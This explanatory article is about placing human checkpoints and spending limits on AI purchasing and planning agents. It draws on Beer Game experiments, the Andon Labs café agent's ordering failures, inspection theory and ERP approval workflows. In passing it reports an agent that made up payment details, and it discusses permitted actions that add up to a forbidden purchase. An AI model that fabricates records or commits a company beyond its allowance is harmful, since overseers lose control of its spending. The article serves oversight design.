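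The more important finding for checkpoints is that differences between runs grew from one stage to the next and, within each stage, from week to week. Long and colleagues compared the orders that each stage placed in the same week of different runs. The retailer's orders differed little, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The researchers call both kinds of growth "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect refers to weekly swings within one run, whereas agent bullwhip refers to differences between runs that should have gone the same way. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changing demand could not have caused it.

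A simplified model in the study helps to explain the growth. Each stage orders enough to bring its stock up to a target of θ weeks of forecast demand, plus a small random error. Its forecast gives the latest order a weight of λ. The variance caused by an error then grows at each further stage by a factor of at least:

1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

For a target of three weeks and a weight of 20%, this is 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6. If all four stages make random errors of the same size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³, or about 28, times the variance of the retailer's orders. In standard deviations, the factory's orders vary about five times as much. These numbers are only illustrative, because the model allows negative orders, which real companies cannot place. They suggest that a check on the retailer's order prevents more trouble than an equally good check on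 the factory's.

### What made the agents more reliable

A common remedy for random mistakes is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer, but this cannot remove a mistake that most of the answers share. Long and colleagues tried it with 10 answers per order and then with 100. Neither noticeably reduced the variation between runs, and extreme orders remained. Long and colleagues attribute this to the models having no sound rule for ordering, since the models overreacted to backlogs and overlooked beer in transit.

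This is probably not the whole explanation, because a consistently wrong rule would have produced the same wrong orders in every run. In the simplified model, any variation that remains after the vote enters the chain and grows there, which may be another part of the explanation.

A budget cap worked better. It limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand, which stopped them from placing huge orders when they ran out of beer. Over 20 weeks it cut average costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for the older GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3% for Qwen. Over 25 weeks it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst run by 45%, perhaps because instability has more time to build up in a longer game. The researchers could set the cap well because they knew demand in advance, but a company would have to base it on a forecast, which may be wrong.

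Further training gave the best results. The researchers had Qwen play many games with randomly varying demand, and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. One model played all four roles and learned from the experience of each. Afterwards no stage ordered 100 cases or more in a week, even without a cap. When they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a problem for real supply chains, where companies seldom show each other their costs.

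Smaller changes had less predictable effects. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the newer models did worse than with the current week's figure alone. Rewording the goal from minimising total cost to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The paper calls the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in its results Qwen's costs rose from $728 to $1,236 and GPT-5 mini's from $2,142 to $2,620. A company that edits its agent's instructions should test the agent again, even if the new wording seems to mean the same thing.

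### Are agents steadier than people?

Other experiments, using a different measure, have found agents steadier than human players. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the Beer Game with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, repeating each setup 32 times over 20 weeks. They measured how much each player's orders varied and compared the results with two earlier experiments on people. Without shared information, the average variance was between 29 and 58 for the agents, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 for the two groups of people.

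The medians are much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people. A typical person was only somewhat less steady than a typical agent, but a few people placed wild orders that dominated the average. This is consistent with the findings of Long and colleagues, who measured whether repeated games had similar results, because an agent can avoid wild orders and still behave differently each time.

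Like people, the agents also gave too little weight to orders already on the way. Jiang and colleagues consider this the main reason why upgrading a single agent could backfire. When they replaced one wholesaler, distributor or factory agent with a stronger model and shared no information, that agent's own costs fell but the total cost of the chain rose. Sharing stock and backlog figures removed the problem. A purchasing department that judged a new agent only by its own costs could miss the increase in total cost.

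Good results on single decisions do not guarantee good results in a chain either. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave five models the "newsvendor problem", in which a seller chooses how much to stock for one selling period and cannot keep what is left. People tend to move their orders toward the last period's demand in this task, and the models did so less. But most of the models ordered too close to average demand when they should have ordered more or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only one without this bias, but it had the strongest bullwhip effect of the five in the Beer Game.

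The way developers set up an agent can matter as much as the model. In a test in *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an agent played the retailer while fixed rules ran the rest of the supply chain. With DeepSeek-V3, costs over 25 weeks ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 across nine methods of organising the agent's reasoning. Costs were lowest when several copies of the model discussed each order, but with GPT-4.1 the same method had the highest costs of the nine, at 54,700. Yang and colleagues also tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and still concluded that no method was consistently best and that agents were not yet reliable across business tasks.

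None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably have lower average costs. In the study by Long and colleagues, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. But lower average costs do not always come with more consistent runs. Llama 4 Maverick cost 82% less than its predecessor and was still the least consistent model in the 25-week game. A company can test its agent's consistency by giving it the same planning week 30 times and checking the worst order as well as the average.

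### Nike's missing and duplicated orders

Errors can also grow for months in conventional planning software. In June 2000 Nike began using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies to help decide how many shoes its factories should make. On 26 February 2001 Nike warned investors that problems with its new planning systems had led to shortages of some products, surpluses of others and late deliveries. It estimated the quarter's lost sales at about $100 million, and its shares fell by about a fifth the next day.

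The trade magazine CIO reported in 2004 that the system had ignored some orders and duplicated others. The system also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could no longer look up what they had asked each factory to make. Nike ended up with too many Air Garnett shoes and too few Air Jordans. i2 replied that Nike had customised the software too heavily and had not followed its advice to introduce it in stages.

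Whoever was to blame, the delay between order and delivery made the errors more expensive. Shoes reach shops months after a company orders them, so the software could repeat a mistake many times before anyone saw the first wrong delivery.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs said the agent at its Stockholm café placed surplus orders because it forgot past purchases. That explanation also fits the café's irregular bread supply. Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, that the agent ordered far too much bread on some days. On others it missed the bakeries' deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

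Memory doesn't explain all of the agent's mistakes. According to the lab's account, which Willison quotes, the agent bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were spoiling too quickly. The spoilage was a real problem, but canned tomatoes were a bad solution. When the agent discovered a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order, which left them to deal with some of the consequences.

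By 11 May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000. Brooks notes that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs, so the surplus orders probably don't account for most of it. The lab's agent-run shop in San Francisco had a similar problem with surplus stock, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

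By November the café had the opposite problem. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes an empty food display. The agent, which by then ran on a model from OpenAI, had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food after seeing unsold pastries go to waste in the summer. A barista said that groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. The report is a weak source, since it says the café launched in June when it opened in April, but the mechanism it describes is familiar in retail. Sales records do not include customers who leave without buying, so an agent that relies on those records will find no demand for pastries and will not order any.

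## Where to place a checkpoint

A check can stop an error before it grows, but most of the orders a reviewer looks at are correct, and the time spent on those is lost. Whether a check pays depends on four quantities: the chance p that an order is wrong, the detection rate d (the share of wrong orders that the reviewer stops), the loss L that the company avoids each time, and the cost c of one check. The check pays when:

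p × d × L > c

Take the seal order just before the supplier confirms it. A purchaser can still correct the 500 boxes for nothing, whereas cancelling them after confirmation would cost €44,000. If a check takes €15 of the purchaser's time and finds 80% of wrong orders, the break-even error rate is:

c ÷ (d × L) = 15 ÷ (0.8 × 44,000) = 0.043%

This is about one wrong order in 2,350. If nobody would otherwise notice the error until delivery, when the loss is €132,000, the break-even rate is about one in 7,000.

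These figures usually overstate the benefit of checking, because L has to be the average loss across all mistakes. If only one wrong order in 20 would cost €44,000 and the rest almost nothing, the average loss is €2,200 and the break-even rate rises to 0.85%. Reviewers also hold up correct orders. If they delay 2% of correct orders, at €100 each in delay and correspondence, every check costs another €2 on average.

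A second check is worth less than the first. If two reviewers each find 80% of errors independently, the second sees only a fifth of the original errors, so the second check is worthwhile only if the original error rate is at least about 0.21%. The required rate is higher if both reviewers look at the same screen and tend to miss the same things.

### All orders or none

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a rule for parts from suppliers that matches the break-even rule for an inspector who finds every defect. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a factory should inspect every part if the defective share exceeds k₁ ÷ k₂, and otherwise inspect none. k₁ is the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ is the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one.

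Inspecting half the parts is never the best compromise. If the factory inspects a share s of them, its cost per part, apart from replacements, is:

s × k₁ + (1 − s) × p × k₂

This is a straight line in s, so the cost is lowest when s is 0 or 1. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit for $0.30, although only 0.015% were defective and a repair cost $30. The break-even rate was 1%, so testing all 60 circuits in a television wasted almost $18. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so checking them all cost less.

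The rule assumes that the factory is dealing with a single part, that it has replacements, and that a final test finds every product with a defective part. It also assumes that defects occur at a steady rate. Planning has no equivalent of the final test, because a wrong order can go all the way to payment without anyone noticing. The error rate may not be steady either, because a new version of the agent's model or one wrong conversion factor can suddenly raise it.

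For this reason, a "no inspection" policy still requires some inspection. SPC for Excel advises factories to keep inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable. A purchasing department could do the same by sampling the orders it normally lets through without review, mainly to find errors that many orders share.

Orders also differ from one another more than circuits do, so the pump maker can apply the rule separately to each kind of order. It would gain nothing by reviewing a random half of them. It might instead check every order in which an agent has changed the unit and skip those that repeat last month's quantity from the same supplier.

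Companies that expect to phase out approvals as their agents improve may have to wait. Papadakis, an engineer, applied Deming's rule to several manufacturing cases and found that inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it. Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they no longer needed full inspection. In several of the cases, the factories still needed it after a long period.

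### Inspection points along a production line

Deming's rule covers a single inspection point, but operations researchers have studied where to put several since Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), which let both the location of inspection points and the share of items inspected vary. It showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an "extreme point", which in the simplest case means that each station inspects everything or nothing. In that case, a line with ten possible stations has only 1,024 arrangements to compare, and dynamic programming finds the cheapest by solving the problem one stage at a time.

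Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, finds the cheapest set of inspection points by searching for the shortest route from one end of the production line to the other. The method treats each stretch between two inspection points as a road whose length is the cost of processing, inspecting and redoing items there. Some inspections have a deadline; for example, a circuit board is hard to inspect once it is inside a laptop. The method enforces these deadlines by deleting every road that skips the inspection. Supplier confirmation sets a similar deadline for checking a purchase.

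This work rests on strict assumptions. Lindsay and Bishop assumed a single line of stations, inspectors who made no mistakes, a constant defect rate and the scrapping of defective items, according to *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006). More than half of the 58 papers on inspection strategy in that survey also assumed perfect inspection.

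Allowing for inspectors' mistakes changes the results. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) found that the best policy at a stage usually, though not always, has one range of conditions for inspecting and another for not inspecting. Ballou and Pazer's *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) found that inspectors' average error rate could significantly change the number and location of stations, while variation in their performance mattered little. A company designing checkpoints therefore needs at least a rough measure of what share of errors its reviewers catch.

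Late checks suit planning better than they suit a production line. According to Mandroli and colleagues, inspecting only finished products keeps inspection costs low but makes scrap expensive, because the factory has already put more work into each defective item. In planning, software can carry a wrong line through later steps at almost no extra cost. If reviewers found every error, the cheapest arrangement for a single order would be one check just before the commitment, which would catch mistakes from all the earlier steps.

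Earlier checks can still help, because one forecast feeds many orders and because some errors are easier to find near their source. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how detection changed along a chain of four AI agents that extracted figures from company filings, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 errors after the first step, such as a dollar amount 15% to 40% off. GPT-4o, judging plausibility without the source documents, flagged 72% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 51% in the final report. A program that compared the figures with the correct ones caught 92% in the first agent's output and 67% in the final report.

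Their headline comparison is less informative. With a check after every handoff, 16% of the errors survived, compared with 58% with one check at the end and 61% with none. But the end check was bound to do badly because it could only detect errors, whereas a purchaser who finds a wrong order before release can correct it. The finding that the first check alone caught 75% of the errors, and all three together only 77%, applies better to enterprise planning.

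The checks in this experiment also left gaps in some reports. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. A checkpoint that rejects an order for 500 boxes without making sure that someone orders 42 instead can leave the pump maker with no seals in June.

Quality engineers also have rules of thumb for placement. Tang and Tang (1996), in *When to Inspect!*, recommend inspecting after steps that often produce defects, and before steps that are costly, that defects would jam, that would hide defects or that would make rework expensive. By these rules, a checkpoint belongs after an agent reads a supplier's email, which is an error-prone step, and before the MRP run, which hides a wrong forecast inside hundreds of reasonable-looking quantities. Such rules need testing, though. Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*,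 tested five placement rules experimentally and found that, for several of them, the condition meant to justify the rule had no bearing on how well it worked.

A company can instead find its own weak points by planting errors. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running chains of AI agents, does this to find the steps where a fault most affects the final result, and puts its checks there. The pump maker could alter one forecast, one lead time and one unit conversion in turn in a copy of its planning system, and measure how much each error changes the total value of its orders.

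### Five places to check

Between the first record and the last payment, a company has five main opportunities to check a purchase.

| Position | What a check can reveal | What it can still prevent | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | A wrong parts list, lead time, unit conversion or stock count | Every order calculated from the wrong record | Later mistakes, such as a misread email |
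| Forecast | Demand out of line with past sales or known customer orders | Wrong quantities for every part of the product | Wrong parts lists and units |
| Whole plan | Total spending, overloaded capacity, orders that conflict | A set of orders that do not fit together | One odd line among hundreds, and later changes |
| Single order | The exact supplier, item, quantity, unit, price and date | That commitment | A wrong forecast, or a duplicate order elsewhere |
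| Payment | Differences between order, delivery and invoice | Overpayment, or payment for missing goods | A wrong order that the supplier filled correctly |

Every change to input data is worth checking, because the records change rarely and a wrong one affects every later planning run. The check has to use a source outside the planning system, such as the pump's drawing, since an order calculated from a wrong parts list will always match that list. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve this. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) points out that agents working from the same wrong evidence may all make the same error, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

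The main reason to check the forecast rather than the purchase orders is that it costs less. Suppose the June pump forecast leads to 40 purchase orders. Checking them all at €15 each costs €600, while an hour of a planner's time on the forecast might cost €60. Checking the forecast is probably also more effective. If the forecast is 10% too high, each purchaser sees an order about 10% larger than usual, which is hard to tell from normal variation, whereas the planner can ask the sales department why it expects to sell 330 pumps.

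Someone who reviews the whole plan can see conflicts that no single order reveals, such as the August seals that took the supplier's last production slot in May. But a plan may have hundreds of lines, and the review can't catch errors made after approval, such as an agent switching from pieces to boxes when it writes the order.

The check on a single order is the only one of the five that covers exactly what the supplier will receive. It is also the last chance to correct a mistake for free, so the break-even calculation at the start of this section applies here.

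The usual payment check, three-way matching, compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice. It would approve the 500 boxes because all three documents agree. Even a reviewer who noticed the mistake at this point would be too late to prevent the €132,000 loss.

Three-way matching catches one kind of ordering error. If the agent emails the supplier for 500 boxes but leaves the order in the ERP system at 500 pieces, the delivery won't match the order and the pump maker will find out, but only after the goods have arrived. Payment records can also prevent a wrong order from being repeated, for instance every month. But three-way matching gives almost no protection against a first wrong order, so a company shouldn't count it as one of its checkpoints for agents.

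### Approving the plan or each action

A person can approve an agent's plan once or approve each action as it comes up. Approving every action takes more time, but approving only at the start or the end lets errors continue for longer.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, and a check after every k steps finds any error in that block, which the agent then repeats. If a check costs as much as v steps, the expected total cost, counted in steps, is:

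(n ÷ k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

For a task with 50 steps, a 1% error rate and checks that each take as much work as ten steps, checking every step brings the total work to the equivalent of 556 steps. The total is 90 with a check every 25 steps and 99 with a single check at the end. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the single check requires the least work, at 63. Better agents therefore need fewer checks, as long as they can repeat a failed block. They can't if a step in the block has already committed the company, so the check has to come before that step, regardless of the formula's result.

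An experiment with people supports the same conclusion. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants monitored AI agents and repaired their mistakes. A model placed confirmation points during the task to minimise expected working time. This cut completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. In an earlier study with eight participants, seven disliked confirming only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task alone. The main experiment did not compare the method with approving every action, and it measured time rather than the consequences of irreversible actions.

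Approving actions one at a time can miss a series of acceptable actions that add up to an unacceptable one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about this problem. If a purchaser may approve up to €50,000, five separate orders for 100 boxes of seals, at €48,000 per order, would all pass, even though together they add up to the €240,000 mistake.

Companies can combine the two kinds of approval. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, a system in which users can review a summary of the agent's plan and then follow a record of each action. For purchasing, a planner could approve 500 seals for June at up to €20,000, and software could check each order against that approval. It would send an order for 500 pieces without further approval but stop one for 500 boxes. The planner would judge totals and conflicts, which software does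 less well, and the software would make the exact comparisons that people do badly across hundreds of lines. The choice also depends on how often people reject plans compared with single actions.

### Every route to the commitment

A checkpoint can catch mistakes only in the orders that pass through it. If a share b of wrong orders takes another route, the detection rate for all orders falls from d to (1 − b) × d. This share can be larger than the share of all orders that bypass the checkpoint, because orders that take unusual routes are often unusual themselves and may be wrong more often. Suppose 10% of the pump maker's orders bypass the check and are wrong five times as often as the rest. They contain 36% of all the mistakes, and the overall detection rate drops from 80% to 51%.

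Emergency orders are the most obvious way around a checkpoint. For example, when a machine leaks and the factory needs seals the next day, a planner may phone the supplier and enter the order afterwards. By the time anyone approves it, the supplier has shipped the goods. Banning such orders would stop the factory, so a company needs a faster check for them. It could have a second person on call to confirm the item, unit and quantity within two minutes, and keep the permitted amount small.

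Amendments are less visible. A purchaser approves an order for 500 seals on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent changes the unit from pieces to boxes. If the ERP system attaches the approval to the order number, the changed order still counts as approved. The approval should cover the supplier, item, quantity, unit, price and date, and lapse when any of them changes materially. Small changes can also add up, as when ten successive increases of 5% turn 500 seals into 814, though no single step looks large. Software should compare each amendment with the last version a person approved, rather than with the most recent version.

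Suppliers can also propose changes by confirming a later date, a higher price or a different pack size. Once the buyer accepts the new terms, they can be as binding as an order it placed itself. An agent that may not place orders above €50,000 but may accept any supplier confirmation can still commit the company to €240,000. If the contract treats silence as acceptance, the new terms can take effect without anyone at the company responding. The check then has to start when the supplier's message arrives, and the software has to reject or query the change before the deadline if no reviewer has answered.

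The general principle, which security engineers call complete mediation, is that the system checks every attempt to use a protected resource. In purchasing, the most practical place for this check is the channel through which orders, amendments and acceptances leave the company, because an approval screen in one application won't cover an overnight job or an agent with its own connection to the ERP system. A check on this channel doesn't cover phone calls unless suppliers agree to ship only against an order number from the system. It also doesn't cover delivery lines that become binding as their dates approach, so these need a scheduled review.

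### Act, notify or ask

Common advice is to sort an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent carries out harmless actions alone, carries out moderately risky ones and notifies someone, and stops to ask before the most serious ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar scheme that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The scheme sorts actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much damage they could do.

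The break-even rule supports the general idea, since p and L differ widely between actions and a check is worthwhile only where their product is high. There is little direct evidence, however. Huang and Zhou show that their catalogue of designs can describe systems in four fields, from loan assessment to hospital triage, but they do not show that the sorting reduces losses. A proper test would give people the same work under different schemes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this by comparing approval of every action, automated review, and rules that users set in advance for whether to run an action, block it or ask. However, the work takes place in a simulated day rather than in a purchasing department.

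The middle tier is the weakest. A notice helps only if someone reads it while the action is still easy to undo. If a clerk at the seal supplier takes two days to confirm an order, and the purchaser reads 90% of notices within that time and spots 80% of the mistakes in them, the purchaser catches 72% of mistakes in time. If the supplier's software confirms within a second, the purchaser catches none in time. The same action can therefore belong in different tiers for different suppliers, and a list that assigns each of the agent's tools to one tier will get many cases wrong.

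Sorting also makes mistakes. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) does the arithmetic for a similar arrangement, where a cheap screening model passes suspicious work to a more expensive reviewer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and the sorting rule sends 70% of the wrong orders and 5% of the correct ones to a purchaser. The purchaser gets about 57 orders, 7 of them wrong. If the purchaser detects 80% of the wrong orders they review, they stop 5.6 on average. The other three wrong orders go out however careful the purchaser is, because the purchaser never sees them.

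Reviewing all 1,000 orders would stop eight mistakes but cost €15,000 instead of about €850. The extra 2.4 mistakes would cost about €5,900 each to stop. If the average wrong order costs less than that to undo, the pump maker should sort its orders. If it costs more, reviewing everything is cheaper, provided the purchaser is as attentive to the thousandth order as to the fiftieth.

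## Spending limits and other triggers for review

A company that sends only some of its orders to a purchaser for review needs a rule for choosing them. The usual trigger is the value of the order, because every order has one and the ERP system can easily compare it with a limit. Other triggers are based on total spending over a period, deviation from past quantities or prices, a new supplier or item, or the agent's confidence, but all of these triggers, including order value, let some expensive mistakes through.

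| Trigger | Example | Errors it catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per order | Over €10,000 | 500 boxes of seals instead of 500 pieces | Orders that are too small, late or missing; large purchases split into small ones |
| Total over a period | Over €50,000 in 30 days | Duplicate, repeated or split orders | A wrong order that fits within the remaining allowance |
| Deviation from the past | Under half or over twice the usual quantity | Wrong units, extra zeros, sudden price rises | Mistakes that past orders also contain; slow increases |
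| New supplier or item | First order from a supplier | Invented suppliers, wrong part numbers | Mistakes in repeat orders |
| Stated confidence | Under 80% | Unclear emails, doubtful matches | Mistakes the agent is sure about |

### Why a cheap order can be the risky one

The correct seal order was 42 boxes. Suppose the agent enters 42 this time but leaves the unit at pieces. The order is worth €1,680, which is below almost any spending limit. With 60 seals in stock and 40 on order, the pump maker would have 142 seals, enough for 71 of the 300 pumps it plans to build in June. If replacements take four weeks and late delivery costs €1,000 a day, the mistake costs €28,000.

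Now take the 300 motors for the same pumps, at an assumed €200 each. The order is worth €60,000, but it is the same every month, and the supplier charges €3,000 to cancel it. If one in 100 orders with a changed unit is wrong, and one in 1,000 routine motor orders, the break-even rule from the previous section gives the value of each check:

seals: 0.01 × 0.8 × €28,000 = €224

motors: 0.001 × 0.8 × €3,000 = €2.40

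A check costs €15, so the purchaser should look at the seals and skip the motors. A limit of €10,000 does the opposite.

A spending limit restricts how much the company can overspend on one order. It doesn't prevent shortages, and an order that nobody placed has no amount to check against the limit. To catch a missing seal order, software has to compare the plan with the orders sent on 4 May, the last day for ordering.

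Microsoft's purchasing agent labels supplier changes by their impact, which makes the label a trigger more closely tied to consequences than an amount limit. A two-week delay to €1,680 worth of seals could therefore get the label "Has impact". But 5,500 surplus seals delay nothing, so this trigger would probably miss the original mistake, which an amount limit catches easily. According to Microsoft, the automatic analysis also covers only emails that the agent has classified as change requests, so it would skip a change that the agent mistook for a confirmation.

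### Caps on total spending

Suppose the pump maker lets its agent place orders of up to €10,000 without approval. Because of a fault, the agent places thirty orders of €9,000 in a month. None of the orders needs approval, and together they cost €270,000.

Under a cumulative cap of €50,000 over 30 days, the first five orders bring the total to €45,000. The sixth would bring it to €54,000, so the software stops it and the 24 after it. The company has still spent €45,000, perhaps unnecessarily, so the reviewer of the sixth order should also look at the first five.

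A cap on an agent's total spending may have to be loose. If the agent's legitimate orders come to €400,000 a month, a monthly cap of €500,000 leaves room for eleven bad orders of €9,000. Caps for each supplier or item can be tighter. The pump maker uses €24,000 worth of seals a month, so a monthly cap of €30,000 on seals would stop the fourth €9,000 order.

The way the software counts also matters:

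- With a cap per calendar month, an agent could spend €45,000 on 30 June and another €45,000 on 1 July. A rolling 30-day period prevents this.
- If two copies of an agent each submit €9,000 when the total stands at €40,000, both can read the old total and pass, which takes spending to €58,000. The software has to reserve the money in the same step in which it checks the cap.
- The total has to include amendments and accepted supplier changes. When the company cancels an order, only the money it gets back should become available again.

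A cap can also block an order that the company needs. Real caps are usually based on a forecast, unlike the budget cap in the Beer Game experiment. If demand is higher than forecast, the agent will reach its cap just when the factory is running out of parts. The company then needs a person who can raise the cap quickly.

### Deviations, new suppliers and confidence

If the pump maker's last twelve seal orders had a median of 500 pieces, it could send any order below 250 or above 1,000 for review. This would catch both unit mistakes, the order for 6,000 seals and the order for 42, but only if the software converts quantities to pieces first. Otherwise the order for 6,000 would pass, because the number on it is 500, the same as the median.

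The conversion factor may be wrong. If the ERP system lists one piece per box, 500 boxes become 500 pieces and the quantity looks normal. But the price is €480 per piece instead of €40, so a price trigger would stop the order. It makes sense to use quantity and price triggers together.

Comparing an order with past orders doesn't catch an error that the past orders share. In the earlier example, the parts list wrongly had three seals per pump. An order for 900 seals is only 1.5 times the correct 600, so it passes, and after a few months 900 is the usual quantity. Comparing the order with the current plan works better when demand has really changed, but it doesn't catch this mistake either.

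A trigger for new suppliers or items sends orders without a history to review. It should also cover new bank details, because that would have caught the payment details that Anthropic's shop agent made up. ServiceNow's purchasing agent combines this kind of trigger with spending limits, choosing a submission form based on the vendor's status and dollar thresholds. Neither of the wrong seal orders would count as new, because the pump maker has bought the same seals from the same supplier for years.

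Confidence scores are attractive triggers for review because they seem to measure the risk of error directly. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software with 85 tools for AI agents, each of which returns a confidence score with its result. A tool's calibrated score is a weighted average of the developer's estimate (30%) and the tool's success rate over its last 100 uses (70%). A score below 0.7 leads to a request for clarification. Tools with scores above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 48% for those with scores below 0.6.

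That difference is useful for sorting, but about one in eleven uses of the high-scoring tools still failed. Pan and Hou checked how well the scores matched actual correctness on only 20 tasks. The calibrated score also describes the tool rather than the individual order, so a strange order can get the same score as a routine one. A company that instead asks the model for its confidence in each order has to test those scores on its own orders, because an agent that has misunderstood "boxes of 12" may still report high confidence.

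When confidence falls below a threshold, an agent may guess from past records before it alerts a person. Oracle's *AI Agent* guide to turning customers' purchase orders into sales orders describes a correction agent that accepts a match if it is more than 80% confident. If matching fails, the agent looks for the missing values in the customer's last 20 orders, and it displays an error only if that also fails. If the customer has just moved its warehouse, those orders could supply the old address.

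Companies can combine triggers, but one factor may then offset another. In Pan and Hou's software, an action's risk rises by one level if it can't be undone, and by another if it affects more than ten records. It falls by one level if it affects a single record, and by another if it stays within the user's own store. A single irreversible purchase for the user's own store would therefore end up one level below where it started. The software always shows a preview of irreversible actions, but I would not want the small number of records to offset the fact that an action can't be undone.

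Every added trigger also sends more correct orders to review. If five triggers each independently flag 3% of correct orders, together they flag about 14%.

### How ERP software applies approval rules

SAP's *Document Release Procedures* describes the older method, in which a company writes "release strategies" ("release" is SAP's term for approval). The company chooses which purchase order fields matter, such as the order's value, and sets the field values or ranges to which each strategy applies. It then lists the people or departments who have to approve, and in what sequence.

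The pump maker might require the purchasing manager's approval for orders between €10,000 and €50,000. Above that, it might also require the finance director's approval, after the manager's. The €240,000 order would need both. Until both have approved it, nobody can print the order or send it from the system. Similarly, a blocked requisition cannot become a purchase order.

The same settings deal with changes during approval. A "fixing" indicator prevents a new planning run from changing a requisition once its approval has started. Without it, the software might change the quantity from 500 seals to 700 while the manager is still considering the request. The company can also lock fields such as the quantity on requisitions, but not on purchase orders. It can allow changes in value up to a set percentage, but this tolerance does not catch a later delivery date, because a four-week delay does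 not change the value.

Since 2017 SAP has also offered "flexible workflows", which companies can use instead of or alongside release strategies. SAP's *Setting Up Flexible Workflows in Purchasing* lists nine conditions for purchase orders, including the total net amount, the company code, the purchasing group and the material group of at least one item. None of the nine adds up spending over a period or compares an order with earlier ones. A company that relied on them alone would let all thirty orders of €9,000 through a €10,000 limit. It would need a separate check, or its own programming, to stop them.

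The amount the software checks may also differ from the amount the company will pay. SAP's *Total Net Amount Not Considering Number of Periods* describes orders that the supplier invoices in instalments. The workflow multiplies price by quantity but ignores the number of periods, so a machine rented for €4,000 a month for a year would count as €4,000 instead of €48,000. In another support note, SAP explains that approval may not start for contracts that fix a quantity, because the workflow reads only the target value at the top of the contract and does not add up the items. That value is typically filled in for contracts that fix a value. A company should test each limit with amounts just below and just above it, for every type of order and contract it uses.

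Microsoft's Dynamics 365 works similarly when a company turns on change management. According to Microsoft's *Use purchase order change management*, a new order starts as a draft and needs approval before the system creates stock transactions for it. To change an approved order, the purchaser must request a change and resubmit the order to the workflow. Approval can have several levels. In Microsoft's example for Dynamics GP, an older product, one person approves a $2,000 order and two people approve an $8,000 order.

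### What vendors document about their agents

Oracle gives agents the most freedom to buy. Its *AI Agent* guide to the Autonomous Sourcing Assistant describes two agents, one that invites suppliers to bid and one that picks the winner and creates the purchasing documents. The customer's policy document sets the categories the agents may handle, the minimum number of bids and a maximum amount per line for each category.

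The spending limit applies to each line, but the agent combines lines from the same requisition if they fall under the same policy terms. Thirty lines of €9,000 could each fall within a €10,000 limit and still go out to bid as one purchase of €270,000. A company that wants to limit the total has to set that limit in its approval rules.

Those rules can stop the process before the invitation goes out and again before the award takes effect, but only if the customer has enabled approvals. Oracle advises making the owner of the negotiation the first approver at both points, so that a person reviews what the agents have done. The owner is usually the buyer named on the most lines. If no buyer is named on the lines, a default person becomes the owner and could have a long queue. In a later update, Oracle added a banner that marks purchases made by the agents, and approval rules that can send those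 purchases to a chosen person or group.

In another Oracle product, "Approve" is a weaker check because employees use it to confirm their own requests. An employee tells a requisition agent what to buy, and clicks "Approve" or "Request Change" as the agent fills in the request. For items outside the catalogue, according to Oracle's *AI Agent* guide to requisitions, the quantity and price only have to be positive numbers and the unit has to match one in the system, so a request for 500 boxes would pass. A newer version can also apply a written policy. In Oracle's example, the agent refuses to look for a new laptop because the old one is two and a half years old and the policy requires three.

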